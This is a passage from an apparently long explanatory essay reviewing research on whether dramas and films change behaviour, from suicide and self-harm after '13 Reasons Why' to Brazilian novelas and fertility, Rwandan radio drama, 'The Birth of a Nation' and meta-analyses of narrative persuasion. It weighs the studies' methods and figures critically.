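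He reanalyzed the same 60 months of data, fitting a curved trend for boys and correcting for the tendency of neighboring months to have similar rates. The boys' rate was still 0.17 deaths per 100,000 higher than expected in April, but it had been just as elevated in March, before the series came out. He found no significant increase over the three months after the release. Among girls, he found a small rise in April and none in March. The girls' April rise could have been chance, but he considered it a more plausible sign of contagion than the rise among boys.

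Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that both of their models had included the trend and the season, while Romer's left out the season. They pointed out that Netflix had been showing trailers throughout March, and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They also noted that Romer's own analysis had reproduced the April increase among boys.

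In his reply, *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer wrote that their forecasting model could only extend a straight line, so it underestimated a trend that was curving upward. He also cited evidence that the series got little attention before April. Twitter discussion of it rose sharply that month, and suicide-related Google searches did not noticeably increase until April 6.

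Romer has the better argument about March, because it is hard to believe that a trailer did as much harm as 13 hours of television. But his method could hide a real effect. He fitted his trend to all 60 months, including the nine after the release, so any deaths the series caused in those nine months would have raised the trend and made the effect look smaller.

Romer later analyzed weekly counts and again found no effect on deaths. Adolescent suicides follow the school year and usually rise from March to April. He attributes the increases that other researchers found among boys to this pattern.

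### A second estimate, and the pooled result

In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (2019), Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues used a longer record, starting in 1999, and looked for extra deaths only from April to June. They chose those months because 84 percent of the Twitter users who posted about the series that spring first did so in April, and hardly anyone was still posting after June.

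They estimated 94 extra deaths among 10- to 19-year-olds, a rise of 13 percent (95 percent interval: 5.5 to 21 percent). Using separate models for each sex, they estimated 66 extra deaths among males (12 percent) and 37 among females (22 percent). They found no rise in older age groups. Their models allowed for seasonal patterns, so the school year is a less convincing explanation for this rise than for Bridge and colleagues' result.

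This study also has problems. The method shown in the series was too rare among teenagers to analyze, and most of the increase involved a different method, which is not what you would expect if teenagers were imitating the series. When the researchers transformed the data to reduce the influence of extreme months, the separate April results for males and females narrowly lost statistical significance. Romer pointed out that the study also found an increase among males in March. According to AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), Netflix made a similar point about girls, whose suicides had spiked in November 2016 and March 2017.

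Meta-analysis has not settled the question. A 2021 systematic review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues included 12 studies of fictional suicides, six about deaths and six about attempts. They rated only two of the studies of deaths at moderate risk of bias, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*. One was the American study that found 94 extra deaths. The other found 40 extra deaths among people under 30 in Ontario, Canada, a rise of 18 percent.

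Together, the two studies give an increase of 18 percent (95 percent interval: 9 to 27 percent). Adding the four weaker studies leaves the average at 18 percent but widens the interval to between 0 and 40 percent. The review did not count Romer's reanalysis because it used the same deaths as another study. The review also found signs that studies that found no effect were less likely to be published. Two of the review's authors had led the two stronger studies, and one of them also helped rate the quality of all the studies. The estimate covers only one series, so it is weak evidence about fiction in general.

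The two better studies of suicide attempts found an average increase of 33 percent, with an interval from a 16 percent fall to a 109 percent rise. Across all six studies, the average increase was 25 percent (7 to 47 percent). An earlier meta-analysis by Ferguson found no evidence of contagion from fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined very different designs and outcomes, such as deaths and symptoms of depression, and left out important studies.

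### Emergency visits by teenage girls

Non-fatal self-harm is far more common than suicide, so a change in it is easier to detect. *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023) estimated monthly visits for self-harm by American girls aged 10 to 19, using a large national sample of hospitals. The records from before the show's release covered January 2006 to March 2017.

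Visits rose from about 9,450 in March 2017 to 10,460 in April, an increase of 1,010. The increase understates how unusual April was, because visits normally fall between March and April. The only other rise in the record was in 2013.

To allow for this, Felton's model works with changes instead of totals. It takes the change from one month to the next and subtracts the change between the same two months a year earlier. This removes most of the long-term rise and the seasonal cycle, and the model then looks for patterns in what is left. It forecast about 9,163 visits for April 2017 without the series. The estimated effect of the release is therefore:

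10,460 − 9,163 = 1,297 extra visits

1,297 ÷ 9,163 = 14 percent

The 95 percent interval runs from 634 to 1,965 extra visits. It reflects uncertainty about the forecast, which could plausibly have been anywhere from 8,495 to 9,826 visits. The actual count was above that range.

Felton then used the method to forecast 61 earlier months, before Netflix had released anything from the series. If the 95 percent intervals were correct, about three of the actual counts should have fallen outside them. Seven did, including the count for August 2014, when the actor Robin Williams killed himself, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Still, the gap between the forecast and the actual count was larger in April 2017 than in any of those 61 months.

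Other details also suggest that the series was the cause. Visits stayed high in May and returned to the forecast level in June, about when people stopped posting about the series. Boys and middle-aged adults showed no clear increase. In April and May, an unusually large share of girls' visits involved the form of self-harm shown in the series.

Felton also considered whether doctors who had heard of the series had started recording accidents as deliberate injuries. If they had, the number of recorded accidents should have fallen, and it didn't. Felton accepts that part of the increase could be due to girls becoming more willing to go to a hospital.

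The result is weaker in one of Felton's other tests, which compares the change in girls' visits from March to April with the change for boys or for middle-aged adults. By that measure, about one month in 20 would be as unusual as April. Findings also differ on who was affected. Le and colleagues found that American emergency visits for suicidal behavior rose among both boys and girls aged 10 to 17, according to a review of 27 studies of the series (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023, *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*). In Ontario, Sinyor and colleagues found an increase among females but not males.

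The release probably increased self-harm among girls for about two months, but 14 percent is only a rough estimate of the increase.

### Why girls' visits could rise without their deaths

In April 2017, 0.28 percent of these hospital visits were fatal, so 1,297 extra visits would include about four deaths. The true number of deaths could be higher, because some people die without reaching a hospital.

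Suppose instead that girls' suicides rose by the same 14 percent as their visits. The estimates by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues imply that about 59 girls aged 10 to 19 would have died by suicide that April without the series. A 14 percent rise would be about eight more deaths, but chance alone can move a monthly count of that size by about 15 in either direction. So a rise that large could easily go undetected in national death records.

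Boys attempt suicide less often than girls but die from it more often. Felton uses this difference to explain why he found a rise in hospital visits among girls while Bridge and colleagues found a rise in deaths among boys. This explanation works well for girls, but less well for boys. If the series had led more boys to attempt suicide, some would have survived and gone to a hospital, yet Felton found no increase in boys' visits. That supports Romer's view that something else raised boys' deaths that spring.

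### Harm to people who never watched

Felton gives an example in which a girl watches the series and harms herself, and then a friend who has not watched it does the same. Or a girl might see posts about the series and start talking to her friend about self-harm, though neither has watched an episode.

It is hard to measure how often this happens. Abrutyn and Mueller used data on social networks to argue that suicidal behavior spreads between friends. But friends tend to be alike and to live through the same events, so two friends may both harm themselves without either influencing the other. Felton thinks such problems probably affect Abrutyn and Mueller's results.

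Some evidence suggests that the series was more dangerous where suicides were already occurring. Swedo and colleagues surveyed about 15,000 Ohio students after a cluster of suicides. Students who had watched the series during the cluster had 40 percent higher odds of suicidal thoughts, while those who had watched it earlier did not differ significantly from the rest. This may be because the deaths around them made the story more harmful, or because students who were already thinking about suicide chose to watch it.

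If self-harm spreads between friends, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate a series' effect. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 teenagers would harm themselves without the series, and that its release raises this to 14 among viewers and 12 among their friends who don't watch. A survey comparing these two groups would show a difference of only 2 per 1,000. It would understate the increase among viewers, which is 4 per 1,000, and miss the increase of 2 per 1,000 among their friends.

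### Stories about coping

Some stories may protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has another option. In a 2021 review, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that stories about people who get through a suicidal crisis can reduce suicidal thoughts. But this research covers news and other information media, and fewer suicidal thoughts do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Bridge and colleagues wrote in their study that nobody had yet tested whether fictional stories of coping reduce suicidal behavior.

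In a survey that Netflix commissioned from Northwestern University, most teenagers said *13 Reasons Why* had helped them understand depression. Guinovart and colleagues identify three papers by a research group with indirect funding from Netflix, and all three emphasize the benefits of the series.

Zimerman and colleagues surveyed about 21,000 adolescents, mostly in Brazil, who had watched the whole first season. Among those who had already had suicidal thoughts, 59 percent said they now had fewer and 17 percent said they had more. Among those who had not, 6 percent said they had developed some. These figures are hard to interpret because suicidal thoughts come and go. People who start out with suicidal thoughts will often have fewer later whatever they watch, while people who start out with none can only stay the same or get worse. The survey, which recruited through Facebook, also left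 out anyone who had found the season too upsetting to finish.

Arendt, Romer and colleagues did better by surveying 729 young adults before and after the second season came out in 2018. Students who watched the whole season reported less self-harm and fewer suicidal thoughts afterward, while people who stopped partway were at higher risk. The later episodes may have helped those who reached them, or people who were already getting worse may have stopped watching because the series distressed them. Only random assignment could separate these explanations.

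In the only randomized study in Guinovart and colleagues' review, Uhls and colleagues assigned 157 teenagers either to watch the third season or not to watch it. Those who watched became more likely to talk about suicide with others. Such conversations could be useful, but the study was far too small to show whether watching the season made anyone safer.

### What the guidelines advise

In 2019, the World Health Organization published guidance on suicide for filmmakers and others who work on stage and screen, and the US National Action Alliance for Suicide Prevention published its own recommendations. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues advise writers not to show how a character dies, but to show that help is available (in the United States, people in crisis can call or text 988) and to include characters who cope with suicidal thoughts. Bridge and colleagues add that writers should not give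 suicide a single simple cause, romanticize the person who died, or present the death as a way to get revenge or bring about change.

The evidence is strongest for leaving out the method. After the *Casualty* episode, viewers who harmed themselves became more likely to use the method it had shown, and Felton found signs of the same thing among girls after *13 Reasons Why*. Most of the other advice rests on research about news reports or on clinical judgment. It may well be right, but hardly anyone has compared a drama that follows the advice with one that does not.

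The advice also covers how producers release a drama. The writers of *Hollyoaks*, a British drama for young people, changed a script in 2012 after working with the Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity. Vulnerable viewers could also get support online while the episodes aired. Netflix first put warnings on three episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, then added one about the whole series more than a month after the release. In July 2019, more than two years after the release, it removed the scene of Hannah's death.

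Promoting sources of help may lead more people to use them. Conversations on Crisis Text Line, an American support service, fell by 13 percent in the 18 days after the first season's release. Sources of help were promoted more before the second season, and the service had about 4,300 more conversations than expected in the 18 days after that season's release. The researchers attribute the change to the promotion. The increase could also mean that more people were in distress, so these figures alone cannot show that the second season was safer.

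## Can drama change births, health and crime?

Soap operas probably lowered the birth rate in Brazil, and a television drama persuaded young Nigerians to take HIV tests. Violent films in the United States reduced assaults on the evenings when cinemas showed them, apparently because young men were watching them instead of getting into trouble elsewhere. These studies covered thousands of towns or hundreds of weekends, or used random assignment, so their results are easier to trust than those of suicide contagion studies, which usually rely on a single release date. Most of the effects are small, though. The evidence on smoking in films and on racial violence after *The Birth of a Nation* is weaker.

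### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.9 in 1991. China's government enforced a similar fall, but Brazil never had a population policy, and for a time it even banned advertising contraceptives. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) tested whether television helped explain Brazil's decline.

Most Brazilians watched the evening soap operas, or novelas, and one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of them. Researchers coded 115 novelas that Globo showed between 1965 and 1999. Among the leading female characters under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Nobody intended these small families to promote family planning. A novela typically follows four or five families, so large ones would have given the writers too many characters to manage. Some of the writers were also in trouble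 with the military government and used their plots to criticize traditional values.

Globo's signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments handed out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, which have little to do with how many children people in a town want. But Globo reached the most developed regions first, where families were already smaller. Areas with the signal had 0.3 fewer births per woman than areas without. Comparing each area with itself over time, and adjusting for changes in wealth, schooling and medical staff, shrank the difference to 0.03, so about nine tenths of the original gap came from Globo reaching areas with smaller families first.

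The fall of 0.03 births per woman is small partly because it is an average over all women aged 15 to 49, many of whom had finished having children before the signal came, and because fewer than half of households owned a television. The researchers also worked out the years in which individual women had given birth, using the ages of the children living with them in 1991. About 9 percent of women gave birth in a given year. Globo's arrival lowered that by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent, according to the later figures in DellaVigna and La Ferrara. An extra 1.6 years of schooling would have had about the same effect. Globo's expansion accounts for about 7 percent of the fall in the chance of giving birth between 1980 and 1991, so most of the fall had other causes, even in this best-documented case of a drama changing family life.

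The 2008 version breaks the effect down by age. Women under 25 showed no clear change. The yearly chance of giving birth fell by 0.9 percentage points from 13.5 percent among those aged 25 to 34, and by 0.7 points from 5.7 percent among those aged 35 to 44. So women still started having children at the usual age but stopped sooner.

The effect depended even more on schooling. For a woman with no schooling, Globo's arrival lowered the yearly chance of a birth by about 1.4 percentage points. Each year of schooling reduced that effect by 0.18 points, so it disappeared at between seven and eight years. Educated women had presumably already come across the idea of a small family in print or among their friends.

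Births dropped soon after the signal reached an area. The researchers found no fall beyond the national trend in the ten years before it arrived, and the signal's future arrival did not predict an area's current birth rate.

### The plots or the television set?

Globo also showed other programs and gave couples something else to do in the evening, so births could have fallen for reasons other than the novelas' content. To test whether the novelas themselves influenced parents, La Ferrara and colleagues looked at children's names. In a random sample of 366 areas, they checked whether the 20 most common names among children born in 1994 included the name of a main character from that year's novelas. They found a match in 33 percent of the areas that received Globo's signal and 8.5 percent of those that didn't. The 8.5 percent is only 4 of 47 areas, but the difference is too large to put down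 to chance. The novelas clearly influenced parents, though copying a character's name is easier than copying the size of her family.

The plots also help explain when births fell most, and for whom. The effect was about 0.6 points in years after a novela whose heroine rose in society, and 0.3 points in other years. It was about 0.75 points for women within four years of a heroine's age and 0.45 points for other women. Rising incomes or better roads could not easily produce this pattern, because the heroines' ages and fortunes went up and down from year to year.

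The researchers' other argument, a comparison with Brazil's second network, SBT, is weaker. SBT relied on imported programs, including Mexican and American soap operas, and its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births. The researchers suggest that viewers identified less with foreign characters. But in areas without Globo, SBT's estimated effect was a fall of 0.4 points, close to Globo's effect, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.3. Very few areas had SBT but not Globo, so the comparison cannot show that imported soap operas had less effect on births.

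Chong and La Ferrara used the same method to study divorce, and found that separations and divorces rose after Globo arrived. In India, Jensen and Oster followed 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, 21 of which got cable television during that time. Behavior and attitudes both changed in those 21 villages, where pregnancies became less likely and people named fewer situations in which they thought it acceptable for a man to beat his wife. Jensen and Oster could not tell which programs were responsible.

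### A radio drama in Rwanda

Entertainment-education is drama made to change what its audience knows or does. One example is the Rwandan radio soap opera *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). In 1994, a radio station in Rwanda had encouraged the genocide of the Tutsi minority. Ten years later, the organization LaBenevolencija created *Musekeweya*, which is about two villages whose quarrel over land and government favors ends in an attack. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love, defy their leaders and start a youth movement for peace.

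In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck describes a field experiment with 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one in each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Once a month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes. People listened in groups, as Rwandans usually do. They had drinks and often shouted at the characters.

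*New Dawn* tried to teach that mass violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share the blame and that traumatized people can recover. After a year, its listeners were no more likely than listeners to the health program to believe any of this, and were somewhat less likely to believe in recovery from trauma. Many had lived through the genocide and disagreed with the lesson. One said "it fell upon us like a sudden rain."

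These listeners' views about how people should behave did change. They were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. A year of *New Dawn* would have lowered a person's chance of telling their children to marry within their own group from 50 percent to about 40 percent. But these listeners were no more convinced than the others that marriages between groups bring peace.

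At the end of the year, each community received a stereo and a set of tapes and had to decide how to share them, while Paluck's team quietly took notes. In the health groups, someone would propose giving the stereo to the local official, and everyone would agree. In the *New Dawn* groups, somebody usually objected, often saying the group could look after it together. The team recorded seven dissenting opinions across the six *New Dawn* groups and one across the six health groups.

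Paluck concludes that people who want to reduce prejudice may do better to change perceived social norms than private beliefs, but her evidence for this distinction is weaker than it seems. Her norm questions include whether it is naive to trust people, which sounds like a private belief. The one question about what people in the community are actually like, which asked whether there is mistrust, showed no effect. The behavioral result also depends on only six pairs of groups. Two pairs tied on dissent, and in the other four the *New Dawn* group dissented more, which would happen one time in 16 if chance decided each of them. The result is significant at the usual 5 percent level in Paluck's own test, but a repeat with 30 pairs would be more useful than any further analysis of these six. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the drama from that of hearing one's neighbors react to it.

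### MTV Shuga and other health dramas

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about the love lives of young Africans, in which HIV is a constant theme. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco randomly assigned young people in Nigerian cities to watch either *Shuga* or a series without an educational message. About eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were twice as likely to have taken an HIV test. Women who had watched it were also less likely to have a sexually transmitted infection. The infection result is unusually good evidence because it doesn't rely on questionnaire answers, which participants might exaggerate to please the researchers.

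In this trial, knowledge and attitudes improved along with behavior. The researchers also told some viewers what other viewers thought, which should have strengthened the effect if *Shuga* worked by changing perceived norms, but it made no significant difference. Nigerian viewers may simply have learned things about HIV that they did not know, while the Rwandan listeners already had strong views about violence. The trial's main weakness is that people watched because the researchers invited them, and the young people most at risk may prefer to watch football instead.

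Radio Tanzania's soap opera *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times") promoted HIV prevention twice a week from 1993, but the transmitter in the Dodoma region did not carry it until 1995. According to DellaVigna and La Ferrara, an older study by Vaughan and colleagues found that people elsewhere cut their number of sexual partners and used condoms more. But any other difference between Dodoma and the rest of the country in those two years could explain the result.

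Educational programs can also have unintended effects. In another Tanzanian trial, researchers encouraged students from 21 secondary schools to watch a series that followed six young entrepreneurs. Two years later, these students were 9 percentage points more likely to have started a business than students at the 22 comparison schools. They were also less likely to pass their final exams and continue their education. The series was not a drama, but a drama with an admirable young shopkeeper could presumably have similar effects.

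### Smoking in films

Researchers cannot randomly assign children to years of films that show smoking, so the best evidence comes from following children over time. In a study published in 2003, Dalton and colleagues asked American children aged 10 to 14 which films they had seen from a list of 50, and counted how often characters smoked in those films. They then followed 2,603 children who had never smoked. One to two years later, among the quarter who had seen the most smoking in films, 17 percent had tried smoking, compared with 3 percent of the quarter who had seen the least.

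The groups also differed in other ways. For example, children who see many films with smoking tend to have friends who smoke and less strict parents. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the first group was 2.7 times as likely to start smoking as the second, down from almost six times. They estimated that smoking in films accounted for about half of the children who started.

In 2012 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking in films causes young people to start, which is probably right. The children had not smoked when the study began, so smoking could not have led them to the films, and a 12-year-old might well copy a film star. But the estimate of one half is much less certain. Adjusting for what the researchers had measured removed more than half of the excess risk, and adjusting for what they had not measured, such as a taste for breaking rules, might remove more.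 In the Brazilian study, comparing each town with itself over time removed nine tenths of the raw difference, and nobody has managed an equally strong test for smoking in films.

### The Birth of a Nation

D. W. Griffith's *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) is a three-hour epic in which the Ku Klux Klan rescues the white South from Black men, several of them played by white actors in blackface. About 10 million Americans saw it within two years, roughly a fifth of white adults. It needed an orchestra and special equipment, so companies toured it from town to town for almost five years. In a 2023 study also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang used old newspaper advertisements to work out when the film first reached each of 621 counties.

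Lynchings became about four times as likely in the month after the film arrived, and race riots rose by a similar proportion. But both were so rare that the estimates depend on very few events. The increase implies three or four extra lynchings across all 621 counties in those five weeks, and only 15 of the counties had a lynching or riot in the following year. By the usual test, the rise in lynchings narrowly misses statistical significance, and the rise in riots is far from significant. Ang also shuffled the arrival dates at random 500 times. Only two of the shuffles produced a bigger jump in lynchings than the real dates did, while about 37 produced a bigger jump in riots. No similar rise followed *Mickey*, a hugely popular comedy from 1918.

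The film's influence on the Klan itself is easier to see. The original Klan had dissolved in the 1870s. A preacher named William Simmons founded a new one a week before the film opened in Atlanta. He placed recruiting notices next to the film's showtimes, much as Navy recruiters later set up outside screenings of *Top Gun*. His followers wore white robes and burned crosses because the characters in the film did. The old Klan had no standard uniform and, by all historical accounts, never burned a cross. White parents in counties that showed the film also became more likely to name their sons after its hero, as Brazilian parents later did with characters from novelas.

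To estimate how much the film helped spread the new Klan, Ang used the fact that a county without a theater in 1914 could hardly show it. Among counties where having a theater determined whether the film was shown, showing it raised the chance of a Klan chapter by 1930 by more than 60 percentage points. That is a huge effect, but a town with a theater probably also had newspapers, meeting halls and clubs, so it might have been more likely to form a Klan chapter even without the film. Ang replies that theaters did not predict Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor had banned the film, and that theaters built after the tour did not predict them either. These are good checks, though Kansas is only one state. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, Kaestner (2023) disputes Ang's analysis of the violence, the Klan chapters and modern hate groups.

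*The Birth of a Nation* very probably shaped the second Klan's rituals and helped it recruit. It is uncertain how many chapters formed because of the film, and an effect on lynchings is plausible but far from established.

Another study of the same screenings, *Reconciliation Narratives*, found that the film also increased military enlistment and made public language more patriotic. The paper's explanation is that the film reconciled white Northerners and Southerners by offering them a common enemy. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for *Top Gun*.

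### Violent films and Saturday night

If violent films make people violent, assaults should rise when millions of people go to see one. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2008) compared the daily audience for violent films with police reports of assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004. The weekend audience for the most violent films ranged from almost nobody to 12 million people, depending on what studios had released.

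Dahl and DellaVigna found that for every million people who saw a strongly violent film, violent crime fell by 1.3 percent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by 1.9 percent between midnight and 6 a.m. For mildly violent films, the drops were 1.1 and 2.1 percent. Films without violence had no clear effect. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

Rain could produce the same pattern by filling cinemas and emptying streets. But the fall in assaults remained when the researchers adjusted for the weather and replaced each weekend's actual audience with a prediction based on the next weekend's. Films lose viewers at a fairly steady rate, so the next weekend's audience shows how popular a film was, whether or not it rained on the first Saturday.

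Assaults fell during the evening because violent films such as *Hannibal* drew young men, who commit a large share of assaults, into cinemas. They also fell after midnight, when the cinemas were closed, because the men who went had spent the evening without alcohol. Assaults that involved alcohol or drugs fell more than others. DellaVigna and La Ferrara add that the fall was large among people aged 21 to 24, who can drink legally, and close to zero among those aged 17 to 20.

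Violent films can prevent assaults without calming people down. In laboratory experiments, people who have just watched a violent clip behave more aggressively than people who have watched something else. The same may be true of cinema audiences. Strongly violent films attract more of the men likely to commit assaults, so they should prevent more assaults after midnight than mildly violent films do, but they prevented slightly fewer. Dahl and DellaVigna take this as indirect evidence that the violence provoked some people, though the difference is so small that it is weak evidence.

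An abstract for a seminar talk, *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, reports that assaults rose in some local markets after violent films, fell in others and did not change in the rest. This may be because what young men do when they don't go to the cinema differs between cities. But when researchers split a national result into many local ones, some will show the opposite effect by chance.

Dahl and DellaVigna found no rise or fall in crime over the three weeks after a film, but could not measure effects much beyond that. It also matters that seeing the film kept these men out of bars. Results for home rentals were broadly similar but less certain. The limited evidence on sales of violent video games suggests the same.

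### Exposure, cost and novelty

These cases are too few and too different to show exactly what makes a story powerful. Still, the time people spent with a story is a poor guide to its effect. Most people who saw *The Birth of a Nation* presumably saw it once, for three hours. Rwandans heard about 16 hours of *New Dawn* and kept most of their beliefs. Brazilians watched novelas for years, but births fell soon after the signal arrived and then stayed at roughly that lower level.

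These effects lasted for different lengths of time. The rise in girls' self-harm after *13 Reasons Why* lasted about two months. Globo's effect persisted, but its broadcasts also continued. *The Birth of a Nation* was shown only a few times in each town, but in many places a Klan chapter formed afterward. Ang finds more hate crimes today in the counties that showed the film, and attributes almost all of the difference to the Klan, which the film helped to revive. A single story can apparently have lasting effects if it helps to start or revive an organization.

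Stories seem to change behavior more readily when the change is easy to make. It is easy to take an HIV test or object to a plan for a stereo, and parents have to name a baby anyway. Having a child is a much bigger decision, but the Brazilian women who responded to the novelas were mostly in the later part of their childbearing years, and for a mother of four, stopping may have been the easier choice. Birth rates were already falling across the country, so the novelas reinforced an existing trend. The lynchings may fit the pattern too. They happened mostly in places with a history of racial violence, which suggests that the film probably brought together people who already hated their Black neighbors rather than creating many new racists within a month.

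The idea that drama has more effect when it shows people something new has better support, because the Brazilian study allows a comparison within one audience. The same novelas reached women with no schooling, who responded most, and women with eight years of schooling, who hardly responded. In Rwanda, the lessons that failed were about things the listeners knew from experience. Smoking in films is a partial exception, since 12-year-olds already know what cigarettes are, but a film can add the idea that attractive people smoke.

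People do not always copy what they see on television. Kearney and Levine estimate that *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality series about the hardships of teenage mothers, reduced teenage births in the United States by 5.7 percent over 18 months. Similar programming can also have opposite effects in different countries. Albanians who could receive Italian television were more likely to emigrate, while Indonesians who received more private channels were less likely to move within their country. The Indonesian study suggests that people had expected too much from moving and that television made their expectations more accurate.

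## How large is the effect of a story on average?

On average, people who watch or listen to a story in an experiment end up about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its message than people who get no story or an unrelated one. In field experiments, the average is about half that, and the true figure could be zero. Stories seem to persuade only slightly better than plain messages with the same content.

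The first two figures come from *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, a meta-analysis by Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025). It pooled 377 findings from 77 randomized comparisons with 24,380 participants, including the trials of *New Dawn* in Rwanda and *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria. Participants were assigned at random, so self-selection cannot explain the results, though it might explain those for *CSI* or smoking in films.

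### How the researchers chose and combined the studies

They searched six databases for work from 2009 to 2020, including unpublished dissertations, and got 8,920 results. They removed duplicates, irrelevant articles, studies without random assignment, and studies that combined a story with another treatment. That left 57 articles. The articles covered films, television, radio and podcasts but not printed stories, so the averages do not cover novels.

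The experiments vary widely, as the appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* shows. In one, 193 people watched either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom about Muslims, or *Friends*, and then answered questions about prejudice. In another, 80 Dutch male students sat in a room set up like a bar and watched films with either a lot of drinking or very little. In a much larger trial in India, 64 of 200 villages, chosen at random, received an entertaining video about iron-fortified salt, and use of the salt rose by 5.5 percentage points.

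The researchers converted every result to standard deviations and gave more weight to more precise findings. Their model also accounted for overlap between findings from the same experiment. Otherwise, a study with 12 questions about one attitude could count for far more than a study with only one.

One coding rule probably pushed the average up. When nobody had clearly predicted which way a story would move people, the rule counted the size of the effect and ignored its direction, which turns random error into a positive effect. If stories had no effect and chance typically moved a study's result by 0.15 SD in either direction, studies coded this way would average about 0.12 SD instead of zero. How much this matters depends on how many findings were coded this way.

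### The averages

In the 63 comparisons between a story and either no story or an unrelated one, the overall effect was 0.236 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.139 to 0.332). The effect was 0.276 for attitudes, 0.316 for beliefs and 0.299 for intentions. With an effect of 0.276, the average viewer's attitude is closer to the story's message than the attitudes of about 61 percent of people who did not get the story.

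For behavior, the average effect was 0.21 standard deviations (SD), with an interval from 0.008 to 0.411. If 20 percent of the comparison group does something, one SD is 40 percentage points, so an effect of 0.21 SD would raise the share to about 28 percent. These experiments show that stories change behavior on average, but the interval allows for anything from almost no change to a rise to about 36 percent.

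The estimate for behavior is nearly as large as the one for intentions, which is surprising because many people who intend to do something never do it. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that stories change attitudes, intentions and actions, and that is probably true. But the estimates for behavior and intentions come from different sets of experiments, and the interval for behavior is wide enough that the real effect could be half the effect on intentions or less.

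On average, stories hardly changed perceived norms, meaning beliefs about what other people do or approve of. The estimated effect was 0.058 SD, with an interval from −0.185 to 0.301. Paluck concluded from her Rwandan trial that drama changes perceived norms more easily than private beliefs. The averages suggest the opposite, but only eight studies measured norms, so she could still be right about some dramas.

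Stories had a somewhat larger effect on prejudice than on other outcomes. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so it is weak evidence that drama is especially good at reducing stigma.

### Laboratory and field

The average effect was 0.322 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.276 in online experiments and 0.112 in field experiments. The interval for field experiments runs from −0.080 to 0.303.

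People in a laboratory, who are often students, watch with few distractions and usually answer questions a few minutes later. People in a field experiment may listen while cooking or miss half the episodes, and the researchers may not come back for months.

Some people in field experiments never hear or watch the story they are assigned. In one trial, researchers mailed CDs of short dramas to low-income families in New York to help prevent their daughters from drinking. Some families presumably never played them. If 60 percent of people in a trial listen, an average effect of 0.112 SD across all participants means an effect of about 0.19 SD on those who listen. So effects may be smaller in the field than in the laboratory partly because fewer participants take in the story, not because it affects each of them less.

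The gap could also reflect differences in topics, countries and participants, so it is better to test the same material in both settings. *Encouraging Community Action Against Teacher Absenteeism* (Wilke, Green and Tan, 2022) did this with short Ugandan dramas about parents who organize when teachers don't turn up. The effects were weaker in the field than in the laboratory, but still substantial after eight months. The study measured the laboratory effects immediately and the field effects after two and eight months, so some of the difference may be because the effects faded.

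*Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (Jerit, Barabas and Clifford, 2013) randomly assigned registered voters to a laboratory or a field experiment and found significantly larger effects in the laboratory. The study used newspaper articles, not fiction, but it is the cleanest evidence that the setting itself changes the size of the effect.

One meta-analysis, *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015), instead found slightly larger effects in the field, though chance could explain the difference. Only six of its 34 comparisons came from field studies, and most of those studies used stories tailored to the audience's culture.

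The field average is therefore the better starting point for forecasting how a drama will affect people at home. The laboratory average is nearly three times as large and would probably lead to a serious overestimate. Even the field average may be too high for ordinary viewing, because it includes experiments in which researchers gathered people and played the program for them, as Paluck's assistants did in Rwanda. But it may be too low for a series that people follow for years, as Brazilians followed novelas, because few if any of these experiments lasted that long.

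The field average is also very uncertain. It is based on fewer than 28 comparisons, and its interval is so wide that a few very large trials probably determine most of the average. The interval includes both zero and an effect nearly as large as the laboratory average.

### How long the effects last

Effects averaged 0.268 SD when researchers measured them immediately and 0.199 SD when they waited between a week and two years. The two averages come from largely different experiments, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how much of a story's effect lasts.

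Suppose every story loses half its effect within a month. Researchers who pay for a follow-up may mostly test long, well-made series that start with twice the usual effect. The average effect at follow-up would then equal the average immediate effect, even though every effect had halved. The bias can also make effects seem to fade more than they do. Online experiments had fairly large effects and almost never included a follow-up, so they raised only the immediate average.

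Studies that question the same people more than once avoid this problem. Almost all of them find that effects decline, according to Rahmani and colleagues, though some still find an effect after more than a year.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for health dramas. It estimated an effect of 0.32 SD right after the drama and 0.23 SD at follow-up. Thirty studies measured the immediate effect and only 17 measured the effect at follow-up, so this comparison has the same weakness.

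### Drama made to persuade and drama made to entertain

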